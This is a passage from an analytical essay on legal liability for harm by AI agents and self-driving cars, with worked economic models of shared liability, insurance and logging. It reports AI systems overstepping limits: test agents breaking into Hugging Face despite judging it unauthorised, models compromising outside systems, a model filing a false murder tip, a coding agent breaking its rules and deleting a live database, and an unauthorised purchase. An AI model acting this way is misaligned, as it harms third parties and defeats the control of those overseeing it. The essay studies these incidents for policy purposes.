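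The state is suing for unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for the two defendants would total at most $400,000. The court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than penalties of that size, though a court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

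The lawsuit does not seek compensation for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim or settle. California's law on reporting serious AI incidents was also of little help. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent, misled anyone or created a public nuisance. California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, so OpenAI will find it hard to rely on its point that no human directed the agents' actions.

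### The possible EU investigation

The European Commission may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. So far the Commission has only asked the companies for information, and a spokesperson said it was assessing their replies.

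The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly. If the exemption covers an agent that has already broken into another company's systems, a laboratory would have more legal freedom to run a dangerous test than to sell the tested product, which would be hard to justify to the company that was attacked.

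### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Anthropic's experience gives some support to OpenAI's point that other laboratories have the same problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised systems at three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing firm, had worked with Anthropic on the tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

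When two firms run a test together, each may assume that the other has checked the connection. The three organisations had no part in that misunderstanding, so it should not reduce what they can recover. It mainly affects how Anthropic and its partner divide the cost, which may depend on whether their contract assigned the check to one of them.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a second report, on unintended actions in its evaluations and internal use. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering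 personal data and submitting anything "destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions".

The model landed on a page with a police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. A person who read the instructions might have considered a false murder tip destructive, but a safeguard shouldn't depend on the tested model making that judgement. Anthropic could have blocked form submissions except on pages its staff had checked. Like the engineers who wrote the wrong inflow into the water-tank model, Anthropic was responsible for both the rule and the system that followed it.

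Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

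The tip did little harm because the police system flagged it as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, which Anthropic can't take credit for. If a detective had followed it up, the police could have wasted weeks on a false lead or questioned an innocent person while the explanation sat in Anthropic's logs. So a log can show afterwards who was responsible, but it doesn't protect anyone in the meantime unless somebody or something reads it promptly.

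A criminal case would be difficult because false-report offences generally require someone to know that the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about this one until September. A claim for damages would also require a loss, and a message in a spam folder causes very little. The main consequences so far have been public criticism and Anthropic's own decision to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the same month, outside reviewers found gaps in one leading laboratory's monitoring of its internal agents.

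### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The third incident involved a commercial product in ordinary use. In late April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it had trouble with a login credential. While trying to fix the problem, it used another credential from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live customer database, and deleting it also removed the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and went ahead without a confirmation prompt.

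PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which it broke. But each of the four companies controlled something that could have prevented the deletion:

| Company | What it controlled | What could have prevented the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model maker | How reliably the model follows written rules | A model that stopped when the rules told it to |
| Cursor's maker | When the agent has to ask for approval | A request for approval before the command ran |
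| The cloud provider | How its service handles a request to delete data | A second confirmation, or a delay before deletion |
| PocketOS | Which credentials the agent could reach | Keeping that credential somewhere else |

If any one of these precautions would have prevented the harm, all four failures pass the but-for test. The Shapley value would then give each company a quarter of the blame. That equal split seems too simple, because nobody knows how to make a language model obey every rule every time, whereas online services have asked people to confirm deletions for decades. A court deciding whether a company had been careless would consider how practical its missing precaution was.

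A backup stored elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have made it much less serious. PocketOS could have kept one, and the cloud provider could have made it impossible for one command to delete both the data and its backups. A court might reasonably reduce PocketOS's damages if PocketOS knew the backups were exposed, but reduce them less if the provider had advertised the backups as protection against accidental deletion.

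The agent wrote a "confession" listing the principles it had violated. This may help engineers work out what happened, but it is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its action. It also doesn't compensate anyone for the immediate disruption, which affected PocketOS and presumably the rental businesses that relied on it. Whether any of the other three companies owed PocketOS money would depend largely on their contracts.

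### When software approves the action instead of the user

Coding tools traditionally ask the user to approve risky commands. If an approved command causes an accident, the vendor can argue that the user made the final decision. If an automated checker approves the command instead, the user may never have seen it, so the contract needs another way to assign the loss.

A vendor could treat a customer's decision to turn on automatic approval as advance consent to whatever the checker allows. Or it could promise that the checker will block certain actions and agree to pay if the checker fails to. In a hypothetical case, a customer pays $200 a month for a coding agent, and the checker approves a command that deletes the customer's database, costing the customer $90,000.

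| | Vendor 1: the customer accepts the risk | Vendor 2: the vendor guarantees the checker |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract says about approval | The customer approves an action by leaving automatic approval on | The vendor is responsible for what its checker approves |
| What the vendor promises | Nothing about how many dangerous commands the checker catches | The checker will block listed actions, including deleting live databases |
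| Most the vendor will pay | Twelve months' fees, or $2,400 | $50,000 |
| Loss left with the customer | At least $87,600 | At least $40,000 |

Ordinary software contracts tend to resemble the first column. They often exclude liability for lost data and cap most other claims at roughly what the customer has paid. This is partly justified, because the customer knows what its data is worth and can back it up, while a vendor that charges $200 a month can't insure every customer's business.

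The first contract is harder to defend when the vendor has made automatic approval the default, as Anthropic has in Claude Code. A customer who never changed a setting has made much less of a choice than one who switched the checker on after reading a warning. Using the checker may also be safer than approving each command by hand, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. If so, it would be odd for a contract to treat using it as reckless.

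Still, the classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, and someone has to bear the resulting losses. A vendor's promise to catch specific actions seems more practical than a promise to catch everything. The vendor can test whether its checker recognises a command that deletes a database, and the customer can see which risks remain. The vendor would also need to say whether the promise holds if the customer changes the rules or gives the agent wider access.

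Losses are harder to recover when a chain of companies is involved. A customer in PocketOS's position has agreements with the coding tool's vendor and the cloud provider, but if the vendor supplies the model, the customer may have no agreement with the model's maker. Even if the model was the main problem, the customer might have to claim against the tool vendor, whose own contract with the model maker might cap what the vendor can recover.

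A disclaimer between OpenAI and a testing partner could not remove Hugging Face's right to sue, because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the evaluation. A rental business that lost bookings because PocketOS's database was deleted would be in a weaker position. It could rely on its own contract with PocketOS, but American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses to claimants who have no contract with the careless company.

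### The FTC chairman's objection to "rogue" agents

News reports often describe these incidents as if the software had acted on its own. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack this way, although the statement it quotes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, refers only to "a significant security incident". In its complaint, California dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

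Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, also rejects the idea. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa. Ferguson argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies claimed a system had slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told.

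Ferguson is right that calling an agent independent doesn't identify anyone who can pay for the damage or prevent the next accident. But his description of the facts fits these incidents poorly. PocketOS's agent broke the rules it had been given. Some of OpenAI's agents recorded in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to join in, but the others attacked without being told to.

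Assigning responsibility by instructions alone could put too much of the blame on the person who gave the last one. PocketOS asked for help with its software and prohibited dangerous actions, so its instructions do little to explain why the deletion was possible. Brinsa distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access, meaning the systems and credentials it can use. Even when an agent disobeys, someone gave it that access, and an investigator can ask who did so, who could have limited it and what each of them knew.

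Ferguson's earlier decisions suggest he would not hold an AI company liable for everything its product does. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews. He argued that supplying a tool with lawful uses is illegal only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. But he supported a case brought the same day against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

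California's claim that OpenAI gave false assurances about its testing resembles the DoNotPay case more than the Rytr case. It is also easier to bring under consumer protection law than a general claim that an agent was unsafe, because the state can compare what the company promised with what it did. A company that made no promises about its monitoring would avoid this kind of claim, even if its monitoring was worse.

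Ferguson thinks the FTC can use its existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. His remarks are not a rule and do not bind a court. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. The PocketOS case illustrates why those developers are hard to hold liable. Anthropic made the model that broke the rules, but other companies connected it to the database, supplied the credential and failed to ask for confirmation.

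## What does each way of assigning liability encourage?

Any one of four companies could have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database, and each may have relied on the others to do it. Liability rules affect that kind of choice, because a company has less reason to spend money on preventing an accident when it expects others to pay some of the cost. Economists call the resulting tendency to take less care moral hazard.

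### Two parties who can both take care

According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, Brown (1973) presented the first formal economic model of accident law in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. In such models, the injurer and the victim each decide how much to spend on precautions, knowing the liability rule, the likely losses and what the precautions cost. Economists work out what each party will do, whether either would change its choice after seeing the other's, and whether their choices minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions.

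*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) added the question of how much of a risky activity people choose to do. Drivers can prevent accidents by slowing down near a crossing, but also by leaving the car at home. If they must compensate every pedestrian they hit, they will drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the damages they expect to pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver owes nothing and so has no such reason to drive less. Shavell found no rule that gives both injurers and victims the right incentives for care and for activity.

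The delivery robot example has two possible injurers, firm A through its policy and firm B through its overseer. Golding, in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, says the legal scholars Landes and Posner discussed this kind of case in 1980.

### An example with two makers

Suppose a careless version of firm A's policy makes 100 dangerous proposals a year across the whole fleet. Firm A can cut this to 20 by spending $3m a year on better training and testing. A careless version of firm B's overseer misses 20% of dangerous proposals, and firm B can cut this to 5% by spending $0.5m a year. Each miss does $1m of harm. The table shows the total annual cost of harm and precautions.

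| | Firm B careless | Firm B careful |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A careless | 20 misses: $20m | 5 misses plus $0.5m: $5.5m |
| Firm A careful | 4 misses plus $3m: $7m | 1 miss plus $3.5m: $4.5m |

The best result is for both firms to take care. Whether they do depends on who pays for the misses:

| Liability rule | Firm A | Firm B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays for everything | Careful | Careless | $7m |
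| B pays for everything | Careless | Careful | $5.5m |
| Each pays half | Careless | Careful | $5.5m |
| A firm that was the only careless one pays for everything | Careful | Careful | $4.5m |

If firm A pays for everything, firm B gains nothing by spending $0.5m on care. Firm A takes care alone because it would rather pay $7m than $20m. If firm B pays for everything, it takes care and firm A does not, for the same reasons.

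An equal split does no better than making B pay, though it sounds fairer. It is still worth it for firm B to spend $0.5m on care, whatever A does. Once B is careful, firm A would pay $2.5m in damages if it were careless and $0.5m if it were careful. Taking care would therefore save A $2m but cost it $3m, so A doesn't take care. The Shapley value also gives the agent and a single overseer half the blame each, so a court that used it to set damages would get this result.

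Under the negligence rule in the last row, firm A would owe $5m if only it were careless, so it spends the $3m on care. Firm B would owe $4m if only it were careless, so it spends the $0.5m. If both were careless and split the $20m, either could save money by taking care. Both therefore take care, but the one miss that still happens each year leaves somebody with a $1m loss and no careless firm to sue.

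The negligence rule also depends on courts being able to tell whether a firm was careful. If courts catch carelessness only half the time, firm A expects to pay $2.5m a year for being careless, and still saves money by it. The rule gives firm A a financial reason to be careful only if courts catch carelessness at least 60% of the time. Firm B's precaution is so cheap that a 12.5% chance of being caught would be enough.

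Courts also need to know how much care the other firm took. Better training for the policy prevents four misses a year with a careful overseer and sixteen with a careless one. If the training cost $4.5m instead of $3m, it would be worth buying only with the careless overseer. The care that is reasonable for firm A therefore depends on how good firm B's overseer is, which firm A may not know.

With these figures, it is better to put liability on the overseer's maker, B, because B's precaution is cheap and effective. If the overseer still missed 15% of dangerous proposals with that precaution in place, the total would be $15.5m if B paid for everything and still $7m if A did. The example also assumes that the number of dangerous proposals doesn't depend on the overseer, although a policy can learn to rely on its overseer during training.

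### Why shared bills weaken care

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström found a general version of the problem with the equal split. He studied teams whose members produce a joint result and whose individual efforts nobody can observe. If the members' shares add up to exactly the whole result, each member receives only part of what their extra effort produces, so each puts in too little. Similarly, a firm that pays half the damages will spend another dollar on testing only if that dollar prevents at least two dollars of harm.

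Some fixed splits would work in the example above, because each firm can only be careful or careless. If firm A paid anywhere between 75% and about 83% of the damages and firm B paid the rest, both would take care. But a court would need to know both firms' costs to find that range, and when firms can choose any level of spending, no fixed split gives both of them the full incentive to take care.

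One solution is to make each firm pay the whole loss. For each miss, firms A and B would each pay $1m, one to the victim and the other to the state. Firm A would then save $1m a year by taking care, and B would save $2.5m, so the total cost would be $4.5m without a court having to judge how careful they had been. But hiding a $1m accident would save the two firms $2m between them, so they would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim before the state found out.

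### One firm, or one customer with two contracts

A single firm that made both parts and paid for every miss would also choose the $4.5m option, since it would keep all the savings. But if managers gave the policy team and the overseer team separate budgets, each team might still leave precautions to the other. A single firm's engineers are more likely to repeat one mistaken assumption in both parts. OpenAI ran both its agents and its monitors, but left its reasoning monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

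Separate firms can bargain instead. If the law makes firm A pay for everything, A can cut its bill from $7m to $4.5m by paying firm B $0.5m to be careful. If B is liable, it can pay A $3m to prevent four misses, which leaves B $1m better off. The legal rule therefore matters less if the firms can write a contract and check that the work was done, though checking may be as hard for them as for a court.

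Firm C, the deployer, could also write separate contracts with A and B. Suppose the law makes C compensate victims, and C can't see how carefully either maker works but has a log of proposals and executed commands. C could charge firm A $50,000 for every dangerous proposal, which is 5% of the $1m harm, and charge firm B $1m for every miss. Firm A would pay $5m a year if careless, but a total of $4m for careful training and the remaining charges. Firm B would save money by taking care too. The makers would want higher fees to cover these charges, but C's total cost would still be $4.5m.

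Under this contract, however, firm C would earn $50,000 each time the policy proposed something dangerous, so it could profit by sending the robots down busier streets. Somebody would also have to decide which proposals were dangerous. If every alarm from the overseer counted as a dangerous proposal, firm A would have to pay for false alarms, so the makers would probably want an independent engineer to review the log.

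### When should the overseer stop the robot?

The example so far counts only misses, but an overseer can also hurt people by stopping. Let *p* be the probability that the robot will hit somebody if it carries on, *H* the harm if it does, and *c* the expected cost of stopping. If a stop would certainly prevent the collision, the overseer should stop the robot when

*p* × *H* > *c*.

Judge Learned Hand suggested a similar formula in a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

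Suppose hitting a pedestrian does $100,000 of harm. Each stop costs $10 in delay and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $90,000 injury to a cyclist behind, so *c* is $100. The overseer should therefore stop the robot when the probability of hitting somebody is above 0.1%. In a year, the fleet meets the following situations:

| What the sensors detect | Times a year | Chance of hitting a person | Expected harm if the robot never stops | Cost if it always stops |
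|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child running out | 100 | 20% | $2m | $10,000 |
| A shape that may be a person | 1,000 | 1% | $1m | $100,000 |
| What looks like a plastic bag | 100,000 | 0.001% | $100,000 | $10m |

The best overseer stops for the first two and ignores the bags, at a total cost of $210,000. If firm B is liable only for misses, stops cost it nothing, so it does best by stopping for everything. That raises the total cost to $10.11m and injures about 101 cyclists a year. If firm B is liable only for harmful interventions, it does best by never stopping. The total cost is then $3.1m, and 31 people are hit.

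Real firms wouldn't go that far. Firm C wouldn't keep an overseer that stopped for every plastic bag, and nobody would buy one that never stopped. But firm C cares more about late deliveries than about a cyclist who can't sue it, so the market only partly corrects the incentive.

If firm B were liable for both kinds of harm, it would stop the robot at a probability of 0.09%, which is nearly right. But courts may not treat the two kinds of claim equally. If injured cyclists recovered damages in only a fifth of cases, a stop would cost firm B $18 in expected damages, and the firm would stop the robot at 0.018%. An overseer tuned that way would look very cautious in court but would cause many of the injuries that courts rarely compensate.

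### What happens if the human supervisor pays?

Making the remote supervisor liable puts the cost on somebody who can't afford it and has little power to reduce it. Suppose firm C employs ten supervisors at $60,000 a year each and has two failed handovers a year, each causing $400,000 of harm. Dismissing half the supervisors would save $300,000 a year but cause a third failed handover. Firm C would keep all ten if it had to pay for the accidents, but would dismiss five if only the supervisors were liable. A victim who then sued a supervisor with $20,000 in savings could recover at most 5% of the loss.

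The supervisors could pass the cost of the risk back to firm C by demanding higher wages, but only if they knew how often handovers fail and were free to turn down the job. Firm C knows the failure rate better than a new employee does.

Liability can still make supervisors more attentive, as the experiments on accountability suggested, but it can also make them too cautious. If the law punishes supervisors for restarting a robot too soon but not for leaving it stopped, they have a reason to leave it on the tram tracks. Doctors who fear lawsuits are similarly tempted to reject good but unusual advice.

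### When one of the makers cannot pay

A small overseer company may be unable to pay for all the damage its product can cause. Suppose firm B must pay for every miss, but has only $1m set aside for damages and no insurance. It will lose that $1m whether it causes five accidents or twenty, so it has no reason to spend another $0.5m on a careful overseer. Firm A, which owes nothing, is careless too. The total cost is then $20m, the worst result in the table.

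Joint and several liability can help. If firm A must pay whatever B can't, firm A does better with careful training, which brings the total down to $7m. Firm A also has a reason to ask about B's finances and test B's overseer before agreeing to work with B. It might even pay for the better overseer.

However, joint and several liability can discourage useful partnerships. A large developer may refuse to work with a small overseer company, even one with a very good product, because the developer would have to pay the company's share of the damages if it went bankrupt. And if both firms can pay and the court splits the cost equally, their incentives are the same as under an ordinary equal split, so firm A is careless again.

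### What insurance adds

Compulsory insurance ensures that people harmed by a small company get paid. California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of cover for driverless testing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. The law firm expects that personal motor policies may shrink as liability moves from drivers to companies, while product liability and cyber policies grow.

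Insurance combined with strict liability can also discourage companies from using machines where they aren't worth the risk. Suppose the remaining $1m of annual harm comes from a fleet of 100 robots, or $10,000 per robot. On a quiet route, an extra robot earns firm C $6,000 a year before accident costs. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm C would run that robot even though it does more harm than it earns, but firm C wouldn't run it if it had to pay a premium that covers the harm.

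But insurance creates moral hazard of its own unless the premium reflects how careful the company is. Suppose the single firm that makes both the agent and the overseer has a policy that leaves it to pay the first $200,000 of each $1m loss. Careful training would cost $3m and prevent four misses, which would save the firm only $0.8m. The firm would therefore skip the training but still buy the better overseer, so the total would be $5.5m. Careful training would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had to pay at least $750,000 of each loss.

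An insurer that could verify the training might cut the premium instead. Preventing four misses would save the insurer $3.2m, and a discount of that size, together with the firm's own $0.8m saving, would more than pay for the training. Greenberg Traurig reports that some insurers already work with self-driving companies to model risk from how people use the vehicles. But a newly learned policy or a new overseer has no accident record, so its insurer has to rely on tests and logs. One bad software update could also cause accidents across a whole fleet in the same week, which is harder to insure than independent accidents.

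Software agents may cause losses too small for anyone to sue over. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised purchases. If this happened to a million people, they would lose about $31m in total, but hardly any would sue. The company would then have little financial reason to fix the safeguard, apart from protecting its reputation.

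Haykel distinguishes three ways to respond to harm from AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability. The "carrot" gives companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits, and it has the same drawbacks as the certificates discussed earlier. The "net" is a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A net would suit small losses well, but its effect on safety depends on how it is funded. If every developer pays the same levy, careless developers pay no more than careful ones. Haykel suggests combining the approaches. One way would be to charge developers a levy that rises with their claims record.

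Penalties can also apply before anyone gets hurt. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to a self-driving car's manufacturer or operator when the car breaks a traffic rule. The notices count towards decisions about the company's permit. A manufacturer would therefore have a reason to find the fault even if its car ran a red light on an empty street.

### Who was in control at the moment of the crash?

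Another simple rule makes whoever had control at the moment of harm pay for it. It is easy to apply if the log shows who had control, but it encourages each party to give up control when an accident looks likely.

Suppose an automated car's software estimates a 40% chance of a $1m crash if it keeps driving, and a 60% chance if it hands over to a driver who is reading. Keeping control costs the carmaker $400,000 in expected damages. Handing over costs it nothing, even though it adds $200,000 of expected harm. A system trained to reduce the company's damages could learn to hand over in such cases without anyone at the company intending it.

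Hawkins, in *‘Eyes-off driving’ is coming, and we’re so not ready*, reports that investigators examining dozens of crashes found that Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than one second before impact. They found no evidence that Tesla was trying to avoid responsibility. Drivers of Level 2 cars must watch the road even when the system is on, so switching it off would not clearly have helped the company in court. But if liability depended only on who was in control, the same behaviour would be very profitable.

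Lawmakers could keep the carmaker liable for crashes within, for example, ten seconds of a handover. That might encourage it to make the car hand over eleven seconds before a likely crash, but the driver would at least have more time. British law sets no fixed cut-off for this purpose. Its test is whether the car's earlier driving caused the offence, which is better than a cut-off but requires more evidence.

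A rule based on control also discourages people from helping. If the remote supervisor becomes liable by taking over a robot on the tram tracks, the supervisor may be safest leaving the call unanswered. Firm B, in contrast, would have an incentive to design its overseer to stop the robot and call the supervisor whenever the situation looked difficult, so that firm C paid for whatever happened next.

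### Why a firm might not keep logs

Most of these rules need good records, but a company may not want to keep records that could prove it was careless. In the negligence example, firm A would owe $5m a year if courts always detected its carelessness. If complete logs give courts an 80% chance of detecting it, the firm expects to pay $4m, so spending $3m on careful training is worthwhile. If the firm deletes the logs and the chance falls to 30%, it expects to pay only $1.5m, which is less than the careful training costs, so being careless is more profitable.

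A court can reverse that incentive by presuming that a firm with missing logs was careless. Firm A would then expect to pay the full $5m. The EU's new product liability rules create a similar presumption when a defendant fails to disclose evidence.

Logs can also protect a company, for instance by showing that the driver ignored a proper warning. Hawkins reports that when reporters asked about liability for General Motors' planned Level 3 system, its chief executive, Mary Barra, said the car's sensors would show "pretty much exactly what happened". But a company that expects liability to depend on who had control has more reason to record when the driver took the wheel than why its software asked the driver to take over so late. Lawmakers should therefore specify what the log must contain instead of leaving that choice to the company.

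### Did liability drive carmakers away from Level 3?

If carmakers pay for crashes when a car drives itself, and drivers pay when the car only assists them, we should expect carmakers to prefer selling assistance. Suppose a Level 3 system causes $200 of harm per car each year and the maker pays for it, while a Level 2 system causes $300 and the driver pays. The Level 3 system is safer, but the Level 2 system is cheaper for the carmaker. Recent decisions by carmakers fit this prediction, though the carmakers gave other reasons for them.

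Stellantis was the first of the three to pull back. In August 2025, Reuters' *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions* (2025) reported that the company had shelved its system before launching it. Three people familiar with the decision cited high costs, technical problems and doubts about whether customers wanted it. Stellantis said that demand was limited but that the technology was ready.

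Mercedes followed in January 2026, when it left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. In the United States, the system worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, by day and in good weather, for $2,500 a year. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran quotes a Mercedes spokesman who said the company didn't want to offer a system with so little benefit to customers. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes also cited the difficulty of getting approval state by state.

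BMW confirmed in March 2026 that it was dropping Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series after about two years. The system worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in roadworks, rain or temperatures below 3°C. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company still gave weak demand as its reason in November.

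The prices make that explanation plausible. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* puts BMW's Level 3 option at €6,000 and a supervised system on the iX3, which works at up to 130 km/h, at €1,450. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey that puts the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly twice that of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. If a carmaker spends an extra $750 million on development and earns an extra $5,000 from each buyer, it needs 150,000 buyers to recover the money, which is a lot for an option that works mainly in traffic jams, even before the cost of any additional sensors.

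Outside analysts put more weight on liability. S&P Global (2026) lists it among the main causes of the shift to Level 2, along with development costs and regulation. Greenberg Traurig writes that some carmakers retreated "precisely because of this liability risk", but gives no source. In *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), TechInsights doubts that demand and profit fully explain BMW's decision, and adds that the company had managed the handover problem but not solved it.

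Fear of liability may not have been the main reason the two German carmakers pulled back from Level 3, though companies may find it more comfortable to cite a lack of customer interest than a fear of lawsuits. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* reports that Mercedes publicly accepted liability in March 2022 for crashes caused by malfunctions in its system. Mercedes didn't withdraw the system until almost four years later. Both carmakers also pulled back in Germany, where the keeper's insurer may end up bearing the cost of a crash. If liability had been the main reason, we might have expected them to keep selling Level 3 there.

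However, liability could have reduced demand indirectly. S&P Global links the tight limits on speed, weather and location to the manufacturer's liability when Level 3 is active. If Mercedes and BMW restricted their systems to slow traffic in good weather partly to avoid expensive crashes, fear of liability made the systems less useful and so reduced demand. Regulation and the technology itself also limited the systems, and the public evidence can't show how much each factor contributed.

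While Mercedes is dropping Level 3, Ford and General Motors plan to introduce Level 3 systems in 2028, and Honda has announced plans too. In January, Mercedes still expected to return with a better Level 3 system within a few years, and WardsAuto reported a target of 81 mph. By November, Mercedes's technology chief said the company would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 cars after 2030, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). A Level 4 car removes the handover to an unprepared driver, but it leaves the manufacturer with fewer people to share the blame, so a company that mainly wanted to avoid liability would be unlikely to choose Level 4.

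For now, both companies are expanding the systems that drivers must supervise. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that Mercedes is giving selected Californian customers early access this December and plans to reach the rest of the United States in spring 2027. BMW will extend its system to city streets in Germany in 2027, according to *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026). A camera will check that drivers keep their eyes on the road.

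Whatever the carmakers' motives, more drivers will therefore have to supervise a machine that does nearly all the driving, and they will be blamed first if they miss something. The carmaker has less to pay for drivers' mistakes than it would under Level 3, although the *Benavides* verdict, if it survives the appeal, will make it risky for carmakers to rely entirely on drivers to keep themselves attentive.
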